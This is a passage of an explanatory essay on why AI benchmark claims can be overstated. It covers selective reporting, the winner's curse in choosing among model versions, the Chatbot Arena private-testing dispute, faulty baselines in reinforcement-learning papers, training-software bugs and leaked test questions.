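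Some evidence also suggests that developers choose benchmarks partly out of custom. In July 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse reported that about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a popular set of expert-level questions, had answers that conflict with published research. More than 60% of the announcements that mentioned the exam came after that report.

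Two other investigations looked for signs that developers' scores are too good, and found little. Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own tests of AI models, took one leading model from each of eight developers and compared the published score on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, with its own result. Some examples:

| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score | Standard error |
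|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | 2.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | 2.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | 2.8 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | 3.2 |

None of the eight differences was statistically significant. The published score was higher for six of the seven models whose companies had reported their own results. Across those seven, the average excess was 1.1 points, about one standard error if the errors are independent. For the eighth model, from Mistral, Epoch AI used a third party's score that the company had endorsed.

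For a single model, this design can detect an inflated score only if the published number is at least about 4 to 6 points too high. It can't detect selective reporting of benchmarks, since all eight companies could report GPQA accurately and leave out another test on which their model did badly. GPQA Diamond was also the second most popular benchmark in Baack and colleagues' data, so many outsiders were likely to check it. Published scores on less familiar benchmarks may be less reliable.

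Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, asked whether models do better on the benchmarks that companies report than on others. The work came from the same research group and Google DeepMind, which funded it and is one of the companies whose reporting it covers. They put many models and benchmarks on one scale by assuming that

score = σ(*α*(*C* − *D*)),

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, *α* is how sharply scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0% to 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%.

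They called a benchmark "optimized-for" if at least one of eight leading developers had publicly reported a score on it. They then chose nine such benchmarks and ten others, all from 2024 or later to keep the two groups similarly difficult, and estimated every model's capability separately from each group. If companies trained their models towards the reported benchmarks, or reported mainly the ones their models did well on, capabilities estimated from those benchmarks should be higher than those estimated from the others.

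They were higher by 0.12 units on average. The best models were improving by about 0.55 units a year, so the difference equals two to three months of progress. To see whether chance could explain it, Ho and colleagues repeatedly divided the benchmarks into two groups at random, and this often produced gaps about as large. The *p*-values ranged from 0.1 to 0.37, depending on which benchmark they used to fix the scale, so they found no statistically significant sign of optimisation or strategic reporting.

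This test could have detected a large advantage shared by most models, but it wasn't well suited to detecting selection by individual companies. A benchmark counts as reported for every model as soon as one company reports it, so if OpenAI reports a programming test on which its model leads and Google leaves it out, the test treats both companies the same. Favourable choices by different companies could also cancel out in the average. With only 19 benchmarks, a moderate effect could easily be missed, and the estimate was in the direction that selection would produce. I read this result as evidence against large, general inflation, but as almost no evidence about whether a particular company chose benchmarks that favoured its own model.

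In the same analysis, Anthropic's Claude models did better than their estimated capability predicts on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models tended to show the reverse. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that the companies specialise. If they do, each could rank first in an accurate table by choosing which benchmarks to include.

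### Measuring how much a ranking depends on the choice

When complete results are public, an outsider can measure how much room there was for selection. Oh proposes three simple diagnostics for cases where system A has a better average than system B over *k* datasets. Let *δ* be A's gain over B on one dataset, so a positive *δ* means A did better.

- **Win rate:** the number of datasets with *δ* > 0, divided by *k*. It fails at 60% or less.
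- **Effect size:** the mean of *δ* divided by the standard deviation of *δ* across datasets. It fails at 0.2 or less.
- **Breakdown point:** the smallest number of datasets whose removal would end A's lead in the average, divided by *k*. It fails at 20% or less.

The breakdown point is found by removing datasets one at a time, starting with the one where A gains most, until A's average is no longer better. Oh calls a comparison fragile if it fails at least one of the three tests.

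Here are two invented methods, each compared with the same baseline on six datasets:

| | Method M | Method N |
|---|---|---|
| Gain on dataset 1 | +1 | +12 |
| Gain on dataset 2 | +2 | −1 |
| Gain on dataset 3 | +1 | −1 |
| Gain on dataset 4 | +2 | −2 |
| Gain on dataset 5 | −1 | +1 |
| Gain on dataset 6 | +1 | −3 |
| **Average gain** | **1.0** | **1.0** |
| Win rate | 5/6 = 83% | 2/6 = 33% |
| Effect size | 1.0/1.10 = 0.91 | 1.0/5.55 = 0.18 |
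| Breakdown point | 4/6 = 67% | 1/6 = 17% |

Both methods have an average gain of one point, but M passes all three tests and N fails all three. N's lead comes entirely from dataset 1. The breakdown point relates directly to cherry-picking because it is the share of datasets that a supporter of the baseline would have to leave out to reverse the result. They would have to leave out only one dataset to reverse the result for N, but four for M.

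Oh applied the tests to the ten leaderboards mentioned earlier, comparing every pair among the top models (usually 20 of them):

| Leaderboard | What it tests | Datasets or tasks | Fragile pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM MMLU | Knowledge in 57 subjects | 57 | 39% |
| Open VLM | Understanding images | 29 | 42% |
| LiveBench | Varied language-model tasks | 21 | 44% |
| Open ASR | Speech recognition | 8 | 46% |
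| VBench | Video generation | 16 | 54% |
| TabArena, regression | Predicting numbers from tables | 13 | 58% |
| TabArena, multiclass | Sorting table rows into several classes | 8 | 59% |
| TabArena, binary | Sorting table rows into two classes | 30 | 61% |
| TSFM-Bench, absolute error | Forecasting | 72 | 62% |
| TSFM-Bench, squared error | Forecasting | 72 | 75% |

The two forecasting rows use the same models and data. Squaring the errors gives more weight to a few datasets with very large errors, and that alone raises the share of fragile pairs from 62% to 75%. Fragility is also more common near the top of a leaderboard, where developers make most of their claims. On HELM MMLU, 53% of pairs among the top ten models are fragile, compared with 20% among the top 60.

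A pair counts as fragile if it fails any of the three tests, but Oh argues that this isn't too strict because the thresholds are lenient and relaxing them changes little. If A needs to win on only half the datasets instead of 60%, the fragile share still ranges from 35% to 75%. The detailed results also suggest that the high rates come mostly from one test, the breakdown test. On HELM MMLU, 35% of pairs fail it, and adding the other two tests raises the total only to 39%. For forecasting with squared errors, it accounts for the full 75%. The main question about the results is therefore whether 20% is a sensible threshold for the breakdown point.

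A pair can fail because the evidence for A is weak, or because A is truly better at some tasks and worse at others. Oh acknowledges that the diagnostics can't distinguish these two causes. Both are a problem for a claim that A is better at every task, but the second may not matter to a customer who needs only the tasks at which A is better.

Making the benchmark larger didn't solve the problem when Oh tested random subsets of the 57 MMLU subjects. The share of fragile pairs was 30% with seven subjects and 39% with all 57. Oh attributes this to tasks in the same benchmark having too much in common to provide independent evidence.

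That may be true, but the experiment doesn't establish it, because two of the diagnostics wouldn't be expected to improve with more tasks. The win rate and the effect size describe how consistent A's advantage is from one task to the next, and adding tasks measures that consistency more precisely without increasing it. If the effect size is 0.15, which fails the test, the average gain over *k* independent tasks is 0.15 × √*k* standard errors above zero, or 1.1 standard errors for 57 tasks and 3.0 for 400. With 400 tasks, it would be quite certain that A is better on average, but the comparison would still count as fragile.

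The diagnostics also work only if the data include the losses. In a table of uniform gains, the win rate is 100%, and removing rows can't reverse the result. If the table has fewer than 25 rows, the effect size must also exceed the threshold of 0.2, because the mean of *k* positive numbers is at least 1/√*k* times their standard deviation. FQT, which deletes a quarter of the data, has an effect size of about 1.6 on its 20 wins, eight times the threshold, so it passes all three tests comfortably on those datasets. The problem is visible only in the results on the other 65.

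## Reporting the best of many versions

A team that reports every benchmark it ran can still select its results by choosing which version of its system to report. Developers commonly train several versions with different data, settings or random starting points, and release the one that scores best. This is a sensible way to find a good model, but the best of several noisy scores tends to overstate that version's true quality. This is called the winner's curse, a term from auctions, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the prize.

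### How much the best score overstates

Suppose a team tries *N* equally good versions, and each score is the true value plus an independent, normally distributed chance error. The version with the best score is then just the luckiest one. On average, its score is too high by the expected maximum of *N* standard normal variables, counted in standard errors:

| Versions tried | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 27 | 50 |
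|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected excess (standard errors) | 0 | 0.56 | 1.16 | 1.54 | 2.00 | 2.25 |

In the invented example of the chat assistant, the mathematics score has a standard error of 2.4 points. If the versions' errors were independent, the best of ten would be expected to score 3.7 points too high, and the best of 27 would be expected to score 4.8 points too high. The excess is smaller when all the versions answer the same 400 questions, because an unusually easy set raises every score together and doesn't help any one version win. If the errors of any two versions have a correlation of *ρ*, the expected excess shrinks by a factor of √(1 − *ρ*). With *ρ* = 0.5, the best of ten is expected to score 2.6 points too high. Ten tries at a training method that does nothing would therefore typically be enough to produce the 2.5-point gain in the mathematics row.

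Versions usually differ in true quality, so picking the best score also tends to pick a better version. Let *s* be the standard deviation of the chance error specific to each version (1.7 points in the example, after removing the shared part), and *τ* the standard deviation of true quality between versions. If chance error and true quality are both normally distributed, the best of *N* versions should score above the average version by √(*τ*² + *s*²) times the figure in the table. A share *τ*²/(*τ*² + *s*²) of that lead comes from higher true quality, and the rest is luck. If *τ* is also 1.7 points, the best of ten should score 3.7 points above average, with half of that lead coming from higher true quality.

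On fresh questions, the chosen version keeps the real half of its gain and on average loses the half due to luck, which doesn't carry over from the first set. Testing a claim about the training method also requires training again, because another run of the same method might not produce such a good version.

Choosing a version by one score also inflates other scores whose errors are correlated with that score's errors. If the version-specific errors in the mathematics and programming scores have a correlation of 0.5, choosing the best of ten versions by mathematics inflates the programming score by half as many standard errors as the mathematics score. If the errors are independent, choosing by mathematics doesn't bias the other scores, but choosing by the average of six benchmarks still inflates each score by 1.54/√6, or 0.63 standard errors.

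A team can also look for a version without losses. If errors are independent across metrics, one version trained with a useless method has a 1 in 64 chance of gaining on all six metrics. If the versions' gains are also independent of one another, the chance that at least one version does so is 15% with ten versions and 35% with 27.

Public leaderboards have a winner's curse even if every developer submits only one model, because readers look first at the top model, whose score was probably helped by luck. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) measured this effect on 14 benchmarks in *SOTA or Luck?*. They split each benchmark's tasks in half at random, found the top model on one half, and scored it again on the other. Over 200 splits per benchmark, the two scores differed by an average of 2.38 points. The effect is about √2 times as large on half the tasks as on the full benchmark. On the full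 SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 programming tasks and had 173 entries, they estimated that the two tied leaders' score of 79.2% was 0.9 points too high. The record on that benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

The best-known dispute about choosing among versions concerns Chatbot Arena, a website now called Arena that ranks models by public vote. A visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site fits a Bradley–Terry model to the votes, which gives each AI model *i* a strength *π*ᵢ and assumes that *i* beats *j* with probability *π*ᵢ/(*π*ᵢ + *π*ⱼ). The Arena score is the logarithm of this strength, rescaled.

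Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, combined data on 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclosed this. They reported that some providers could test many versions of a model under anonymous names, see the scores privately and publish only one.

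To count the private versions, Singh and colleagues collected about 5,800 contests from the site between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them. They attributed ten versions to Google and 27 to Meta. Meta's 27 were all tested in March, just before it released its Llama 4 models. Another 16 on the Arena's image leaderboard brought Meta's total to 43. Models sometimes misidentify their makers, so some attributions may be wrong. The abstract of the conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* attributes the 27 versions to "one provider" without naming Meta. Singh and colleagues couldn't see the private versions' scores, so they couldn't measure how much Meta gained from having so many to choose from.

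They estimated the possible gain by simulation, drawing versions from a model family with an average score of 1200 and recording the best score. They report a gain of about 50 points from 20 versions in one passage and about 100 points from ten in another. In a second simulation, a provider with a weaker model family overtook a stronger rival by testing several versions while the rival submitted one.

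They then tried it on the real Arena. Two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. If the published margins are the usual 95% intervals, the gap between the identical copies is about 1.1 standard errors, which is ordinary noise. The gap between the different versions is about 2.2 standard errors, so at least part of it probably reflects a real difference between them.

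Testing more versions also brings in more data, because a provider can record the prompts that visitors send to its models. To see what such data is worth, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model, changing only the share of Arena data in the mix. They tested them on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 Arena prompts with an LLM judge, and on MMLU, a test of general knowledge:

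| Share of Arena data | Win rate against Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled while general knowledge didn't improve. New votes wouldn't remove this kind of gain, because the model really is better at answering the prompts that Arena visitors write. Also, 7.3% of the Arena prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January.

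### The Llama 4 episode

In early April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on the Arena. According to the press report *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, users were confused because they preferred some of the models ranked below it. The Arena had ranked "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", which differed from the model Meta had released. The Arena's operators said that this version was customised for human preference and that Meta should have made this clearer (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). They published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's contests and added the public version to the site.

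The problem in this episode was that the score belonged to an experimental version, not the model people could download. Visitors may well have preferred the experimental version's answers, in which case more votes would have confirmed its score, so the winner's curse isn't needed to explain what happened.

### The operators' reply

The operators of the site, then called LMArena, disputed most of the paper's claims in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*.

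**The size of the gain.** The operators objected that the original simulation only drew random numbers with an arbitrary spread. The choice of spread does matter a great deal. The best of 20 draws is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so a 50-point rise from 20 versions implies a standard deviation of about 27 points, and a 100-point rise from ten versions implies about 65. In the operators' own simulation, which started from real Arena data and used identical versions, the best of 50 scored about 11 points too high after 3,000 votes.

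That roughly agrees with the winner's curse formula. With 3,000 votes against equally strong opponents, the standard error is about 6 points, and the formula gives 2.25 times that, or about 14. Whether 11 points is negligible, as the operators believe, depends on how close the competition is. Hays, Li and colleagues noted in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) that the top model won 58% of its contests against the model in 20th place, which corresponds to a gap of about 56 Arena points. If the models between them were evenly spaced, 11 points would move a model up three or four places.

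**Real differences between versions.** In a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, the operators said that the paper's simulation confused luck with real differences in quality. They argued that helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's purpose. They are right about the released model. But if one provider picks from 27 versions and another submits its only candidate, an accurate ranking of the two released models can still mislead readers about which provider has the better methods.

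The operators pointed out that the intervals for the two identical copies overlapped, so the scores didn't conflict. Singh and colleagues' argument doesn't depend on a conflict, because a provider that can publish the higher of two noisy scores benefits from the noise.

The operators said their testing policy had been public since March 2024 and any provider could submit as many versions as capacity allowed. They had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025, more than xAI or OpenAI had tested. Singh and colleagues had found no private models from academic laboratories and suspected that only some providers knew about the option.

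Singh and colleagues noted that ArenaHard has no human votes, so the experiment provides only uncertain evidence about Arena scores. They chose ArenaHard because its rankings have a 98.6% correlation with the Arena's. That figure comes from models trained in the ordinary way, and it might not hold for a model trained specifically on Arena prompts.

The operators put the share of open models at 40.9%. They said the paper had reported 8.8% and had left out models such as Llama. Singh and colleagues count models with downloadable weights separately from fully open-source ones.

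The operators had also said in their first public response that they publish scores only for models that providers release. This rule prevents a company from advertising a model that nobody can use, but Willison found it disappointing because a provider could still test dozens of versions and release the one with the highest score.

### What changed at the Arena

The operators promised some changes in their reply and made others later. In May, LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* (2025) said that if a provider had tested more than ten models in parallel, the released model's score would be "provisional" until it had 2,000 fresh votes. The policy also introduced a public list of retired models. Arena broadened the rule in September, and according to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), any model tested anonymously before release now carries a "preliminary" tag until it has enough fresh votes.

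Arena has a separate rule for the Llama 4 problem. The April version of its policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), requires a provider that wants a score before public release to confirm in writing that it will release the same model. If the models differ, Arena removes the entry until it can test the released one.

Singh and colleagues' two main recommendations were to publish the score of every version tested and to limit each provider to, for example, three private versions at a time. Arena has adopted neither. Its latest policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still lets providers test multiple versions and sets no limit on how many. It promises the results of unreleased models only to their makers.

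New votes reduce the excess only gradually if the old votes still count. An excess of 11 points after 3,000 votes would still be about 6.6 points after 2,000 more. Dropping the old votes would remove the excess at once. Arena can do this, and in July 2026 it recalculated one model's scores on four leaderboards using only votes from that month onwards.

Publishing every score wouldn't completely solve the problem either. Hays and colleagues proved that, under the Arena's ranking method, openly submitting several copies of one model can raise a provider's chance of coming first, because each copy is another chance at a lucky high score. They propose that providers rank their own models in advance. If the votes produce a different order, all the models involved get the lowest score among them, so a lucky copy no longer helps the provider.

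### Correcting for the number of tries

The simplest remedy is for developers to state how many versions they tried and how they chose among them. Readers can then compare the reported gain with the gain expected from selection alone. But that expected gain also depends on how correlated the versions are, which outsiders can't measure when the losing versions are secret.

Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, assume a minimum correlation between hidden versions and find the largest number of versions for which a lead would still be statistically significant. In their illustrations, 27 correlated versions require the same significance threshold as 5 to 19 independent ones.

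They applied this to the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked models by their average on six benchmarks. The top model led its comparator by 2.61 standard errors. At the correlations they considered most relevant, that lead would remain significant with up to roughly 13 to 17 hidden versions. With 27, it would remain significant only if the correlation were at least 0.69, or 0.85 after allowing for error in the other estimates. Of the 394 leads between neighbouring models, 391 were too small to be significant even without any selection.

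Yang and Chen found that the correlation can be low even for near-identical versions of one model. Five versions of a small Qwen model had a correlation of about 0.9 when the researchers pooled all the answers from two benchmarks. But the correlation between the errors in the versions' average scores was only 0.46, because the smaller benchmark contributed 91% of the chance variation in the average. This correlation rose to 0.92 when the researchers treated whole MMLU subjects, rather than single questions, as the random sample.

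A developer can avoid these assumptions by scoring the chosen version again on data that played no part in the choice, but the new score is less precise. If the team in the invented example chooses a version on 200 mathematics questions and reports its score on the other 200, the standard error rises from 2.4 points to 3.4. The team can also use the second set only once, because if it dislikes the new score and picks another version, it has started selecting on that set too.

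When there are too few tasks to hold any back, evaluators can estimate the excess and subtract it. Xu and colleagues do this by repeatedly drawing a smaller random sample of a benchmark's tasks, such as 268 of 500, with repeats allowed. They find the top model in each sample and measure how far its score there exceeds its score on the full benchmark. They then average these differences and scale the average down to the full number of tasks. In their split-half test, this correction reduced the mean error for the top model from 2.38 points to 0.73. In simulations where they knew the true scores, the average excess fell from 1.41 points to 0.21.

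The method can overcorrect when real differences between models are about as large as the noise. It also requires every candidate's results on each task, so only the developer, or a leaderboard that kept all the results, can apply it to private versions.

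## Comparison errors that raise every score at once

A team that reports every benchmark and trains only one version can still publish false gains. Each gain in a results table is the new system's score minus the baseline's. If a mistake costs the baseline *e* points on a benchmark, then

measured gain = true gain + *e* + chance error.

Evaluators usually run the baseline with the same software and settings throughout, so one mistake can add a false gain to every row.

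### A wrong setting worth eight points

Suppose a scoring program counts an answer only if the model puts it in a box. A team includes this instruction in the new system's prompts but forgets it in the baseline's, which lowers the baseline's score by 8 points on each of five 400-question benchmarks. Suppose also that the new system's training method has no effect.

| Benchmark | Baseline, correct prompt | Baseline, wrong prompt | New system | Published gain | Gain with correct prompt |
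|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62.0 | 54.0 | 63.5 | +9.5 | +1.5 |
| B | 48.0 | 40.0 | 46.0 | +6.0 | −2.0 |
| C | 71.0 | 63.0 | 71.5 | +8.5 | +0.5 |
| D | 55.0 | 47.0 | 54.0 | +7.0 | −1.0 |
| E | 40.0 | 32.0 | 42.0 | +10.0 | +2.0 |

The useless method has three small gains and two small losses with the correct prompt, but with the wrong one it wins all five comparisons, each by more than twice the standard error of about 2.4 points. If the errors are independent, the wrong prompt raises the chance of five gains out of five from 3% to 99.8%. Standard errors don't reflect this bias, and a larger benchmark would only measure the false 8-point gain more precisely.

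Using the same prompt for both systems doesn't always solve the problem. If neither prompt mentions boxed answers but the new training rewards them, only the trained model will give them. Its higher score is real, but adding one sentence to the baseline's prompt could have produced the same gain.

### Seven papers on reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding some of its answers, which makes similar answers more likely. In mathematics, a program can give a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else. In 2025, several papers reported large gains from rewards that carried little or no information. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that rewarding answers at random raised the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, by 21.4 points on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems. Rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1 points.

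Chandak, Goel and Prabhu (2025), in *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, including this one. They compared each paper's score for the untrained model with official or independent scores for the same model. Most of the papers reported baseline scores that were significantly too low, and in several cases the trained model scored below the untrained model when the untrained model was run properly. The likely causes included unfamiliar answer formats, programs that failed to find the answer in the output, short limits on output length, and poor choices of temperature (a setting for how randomly the model picks its words).

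Shao and colleagues had reported a baseline of 49.4% on MATH-500. The independent figure was 64.3%, from Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*. (Prabhu worked on both this evaluation and the critique.) Replacing the baseline changes the results as follows:

| What the training rewarded | Reported gain | Score after training | Gain over 64.3% |
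|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | +29.1 | 78.5 | +14.2 |
| The model's own most common answer | +27.1 | 76.5 | +12.2 |
| Correct answers to a single problem | +26.0 | 75.4 | +11.1 |
| Selected wrong answers | +24.1 | 73.5 | +9.2 |
| Answers picked at random | +21.4 | 70.8 | +6.5 |
| Any answer in a box | +13.8 | 63.2 | −1.1 |

The model that learned only to box its answers scores slightly below the untrained one. Chandak and colleagues used an earlier version of the paper, which reported a 16.4-point gain for this reward. That gain would put the model slightly above the untrained one. Either way, the gain over the untrained model is about zero, as Graphcore Research's review of the paper, *Spurious Rewards*, also estimated.

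This subtraction compares scores from two different setups, so it isn't a proper re-evaluation. The setup that gave the untrained model 64.3% might also raise the trained models' scores, but Chandak and colleagues compared published numbers and didn't rerun the trained models. The gain from random rewards in a good setup is therefore probably between 6.5 and 21.4 points, and the published numbers aren't enough to narrow that range.

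A second paper, *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025), reported that training on a single problem raised a smaller Qwen model from 36.0% to 73.6% on MATH-500. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured the untrained model at 51.7%, which cuts the gain from 37.6 points to a still large 21.9.

Baobao Algorithm Notes' *Do Recent LLM‑RL Papers Overstate Their Gains*, a summary of the critique, lists these problems in the other five:

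- *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* rewarded a model for being confident. The untrained model often failed to follow the required answer format on grade-school problems, and with the usual boxed format it beat the trained model.
- *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* also used the model's certainty as the reward. The trained model didn't beat the official score of the untrained model, which had seen a few worked examples in its prompt.
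- *Verifree* trained models without a program to check their answers. It compared them at a temperature of zero, which the documentation for Qwen3 advises against.
- *Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization* trained a model to concentrate on its likeliest outputs, and used a very low temperature that reduced the baseline score.
- *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* rewarded agreement among a model's own answers. Its starting scores were much lower than those found elsewhere, possibly because of the temperature or the prompt.

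Chandak and colleagues concede that it isn't fully fair to compare a trained model that sees no worked examples with an untrained one that does. They argue that a method said to improve reasoning should at least beat adding examples to the prompt, which requires no training. This is a reasonable standard for claims about reasoning, but a method that doesn't meet it could still be useful to people who don't want to write examples. The critique also can't show how common bad baselines are, because its authors chose the seven papers for their popularity.

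### How the Spurious Rewards team responded

In June 2025, the Spurious Rewards team's *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* acknowledged that papers can report different baselines because models are sensitive to prompts, but maintained that the results held across several prompts. It also reported that meaningless filler text in the prompt raised the untrained model's MATH-500 score 19.4 points above its score with Qwen's default prompt. If the default score was again 49.4%, the filler text raised it to about 69%, within two points of the model trained on random rewards.

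This partly supports both sides. The team had shown that a random reward can change a model's score, and the critics had shown that a change of that size needn't involve any new ability. Nathan Lambert, who co-wrote the paper, had already written in *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* that much small-scale work of this kind is partly about formatting. The abstract of the February 2026 version warns that random rewards can produce large gains in Qwen models "that do not reflect genuine capability improvements".

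### Noise in single scores and shifts in all of them

Hochlehnert and colleagues also measured how much scores depend on details that papers often leave out. They ran nine models 20 times each, changing only the random seed, which determines the random choices a model makes. Scores varied by up to 15 points on AIME'24, a competition with 30 problems worth 3.3 points each, and by up to 13 points on AMC'23, which has 40 problems worth 2.5 points each. This variation doesn't favour either system, and averaging over ten runs greatly reduces it.

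Evaluation settings are more dangerous because one choice can affect every benchmark. Changing the temperature moved scores by up to 15 points. The same model's AIME'24 score differed by up to 8 points between computing clusters, even after averaging over several seeds. If a team takes its baseline scores from another paper, those scores include the effects of that paper's settings and hardware.

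Even identical settings can favour one system. Leaving out the chat template (the standard formatting of a conversation) lowered the scores of models trained to follow instructions. But Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization*, found that Qwen models without this training did much worse with the template. Using the same template setting for a model before and after training can therefore underrate either version. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend choosing the best settings for each model separately and then keeping them fixed across tasks.

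Another mistake is giving the systems different numbers of attempts. Tu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) report in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* that papers often let the trained model try each problem many times and give the baseline far fewer tries. That raises the trained model's score on any benchmark where an extra try can help.

Careful re-evaluation can raise a published score as well as lower it. Tu and colleagues tested one trained model on six mathematics benchmarks and scored it 8.7 points below the published result on Minerva but 6.4 points above it on AMC'23. Across all six, the differences almost exactly cancelled out.

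### Gains that survived re-evaluation

Hochlehnert and colleagues then tested published models on six mathematics benchmarks with one standard procedure. Some of these models were made by applying reinforcement learning to a small model already trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model. Most of them showed no significant improvement over that small model. For example, the re-evaluation didn't reproduce the 10–15% gains reported for Open-RS. DeepScaleR was the only one of these models with robust gains across benchmarks.

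Reinforcement learning worked better on models without such preparation. Oat-Zero, a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained with reinforcement learning, beat the original model on all six benchmarks, by 0.1 to 17.1 points. But it beat the Qwen developers' own instruction-tuned version on only two of them. Neither comparison contains an error, so whether Oat-Zero improves on every benchmark depends entirely on the baseline.

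Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, did better. The baseline in this table is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and both OpenThinker models learned from the written reasoning of stronger models:

| Benchmark | Baseline | OpenThinker | OpenThinker2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME'24 | 12.3 | 30.5 | 53.0 |
| AIME'25 | 7.3 | 26.0 | 41.0 |
| AMC'23 | 52.8 | 71.4 | 87.0 |
| MATH-500 | 77.1 | 88.3 | 81.6 |
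| Minerva | 34.9 | 37.9 | 33.9 |
| OlympiadBench | 38.7 | 55.6 | 46.9 |

OpenThinker still improved on every benchmark when retested under a standard procedure with repeated runs and suitable settings for each model. The gains are above 11 points on every benchmark except Minerva, where the 3-point gain is smaller than the variation between runs. A shared mistake in the original evaluation can't explain these results, though they cover only mathematics.

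Hochlehnert and colleagues write that supervised methods beat the baseline on all benchmarks, but OpenThinker2 scores one point below it on Minerva. OpenThinker2 scores much higher than OpenThinker on the three competition tests and lower on the other three. Hochlehnert and colleagues note that the announcement of OpenThinker2 left out the benchmarks on which it got worse, and they suspect that its developers selected training data that suited the reported tests.

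### A bug that weakened only the baseline

The standard way to train a reasoning model is supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. Several papers proposed mixing the two and reported better results than the standard sequence. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech and colleagues, 2026) traced much of this advantage to two bugs in widely used training software.

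The more serious bug was in DeepSpeed, a program for training large models. To save memory, such programs split each batch of examples into smaller ones, calculate an adjustment to the model from each, and add up the adjustments before applying them. In one memory-saving mode, DeepSpeed applied only the adjustment from the first small batch. With eight small batches, training would ignore seven-eighths of the examples without any error message.

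The other bug was in how the software averaged errors across batches. Suppose one small batch has 100 tokens with an average error of 2, and another has 900 tokens with an average error of 1. The correct average over all tokens is 1.1, but the software would have averaged the two averages and gotten 1.5, giving too much weight to the tokens in the shorter batch.

The mixed methods used different software and so avoided the DeepSpeed bug, which weakened only the fine-tuned baseline. Limozin and colleagues trained that baseline with and without the bugs, three times each:

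| Benchmark | With both bugs | Both fixed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 24 | 25.8 | 34.9 | +9.1 |
| AIME 25 | 25.2 | 28.2 | +3.0 |
| AMC | 59.0 | 65.5 | +6.5 |
| MATH-500 | 85.9 | 89.7 | +3.8 |
| OlympiadBench | 50.4 | 55.6 | +5.2 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 43.8 | 49.8 | +6.0 |

A new method no better than correct fine-tuning would have appeared to beat the faulty baseline by 3 to 9 points on every metric. Fixing only the DeepSpeed bug raised the baseline's average from 48.3 to 53.4, and fixing both bugs raised it to 54.0. A separate program without the bugs averaged 53.8, which is good evidence that the corrected score is right.

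With the bugs fixed, the standard sequence averaged 57.0 on six mathematics benchmarks, 3.8 points above SRFT, the best published mixed method. On Llama-3.1-8B, a model with less mathematical training, it led the best mixed method by 22.2 points. However, SRFT's reported scores were higher on AMC and on the average of three tests outside mathematics.

SRFT's fine-tuned baseline was weak because of its training settings, not a bug. SRFT's developers had used a learning rate (the size of each adjustment) ten times lower than other teams used. Better settings raised the baseline's average by 5.5 points and cut SRFT's lead over it from 7.6 points to 2.1. Another team had copied its baseline scores from an affected paper, so several papers with the same conclusion were not fully independent evidence for it. "Results missing from the published literature" covers this problem across whole fields.

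Two of the five teams hadn't published enough detail to confirm that the bugs affected their baselines. Limozin and colleagues didn't test whether mixed training helps a model that has already been fine-tuned correctly, so their results refute the published comparisons but not the general idea of mixing.

### Leaked test questions

Contamination means that a model saw the test questions during training. It can give that model an advantage on every leaked benchmark over a rival that hasn't seen the questions. Even when two systems start from the same contaminated model, one still has an advantage if its new training makes memorised answers easier to retrieve.

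Wu, Zhang and colleagues tested for contamination by giving models the first 60% of each problem. From that partial text, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems word for word and answered 53.6% correctly. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. Qwen completed none of the problems from a newer test. It could also complete many problems from AMC and AIME 2024, so several benchmarks that often appear together in results tables had leaked.

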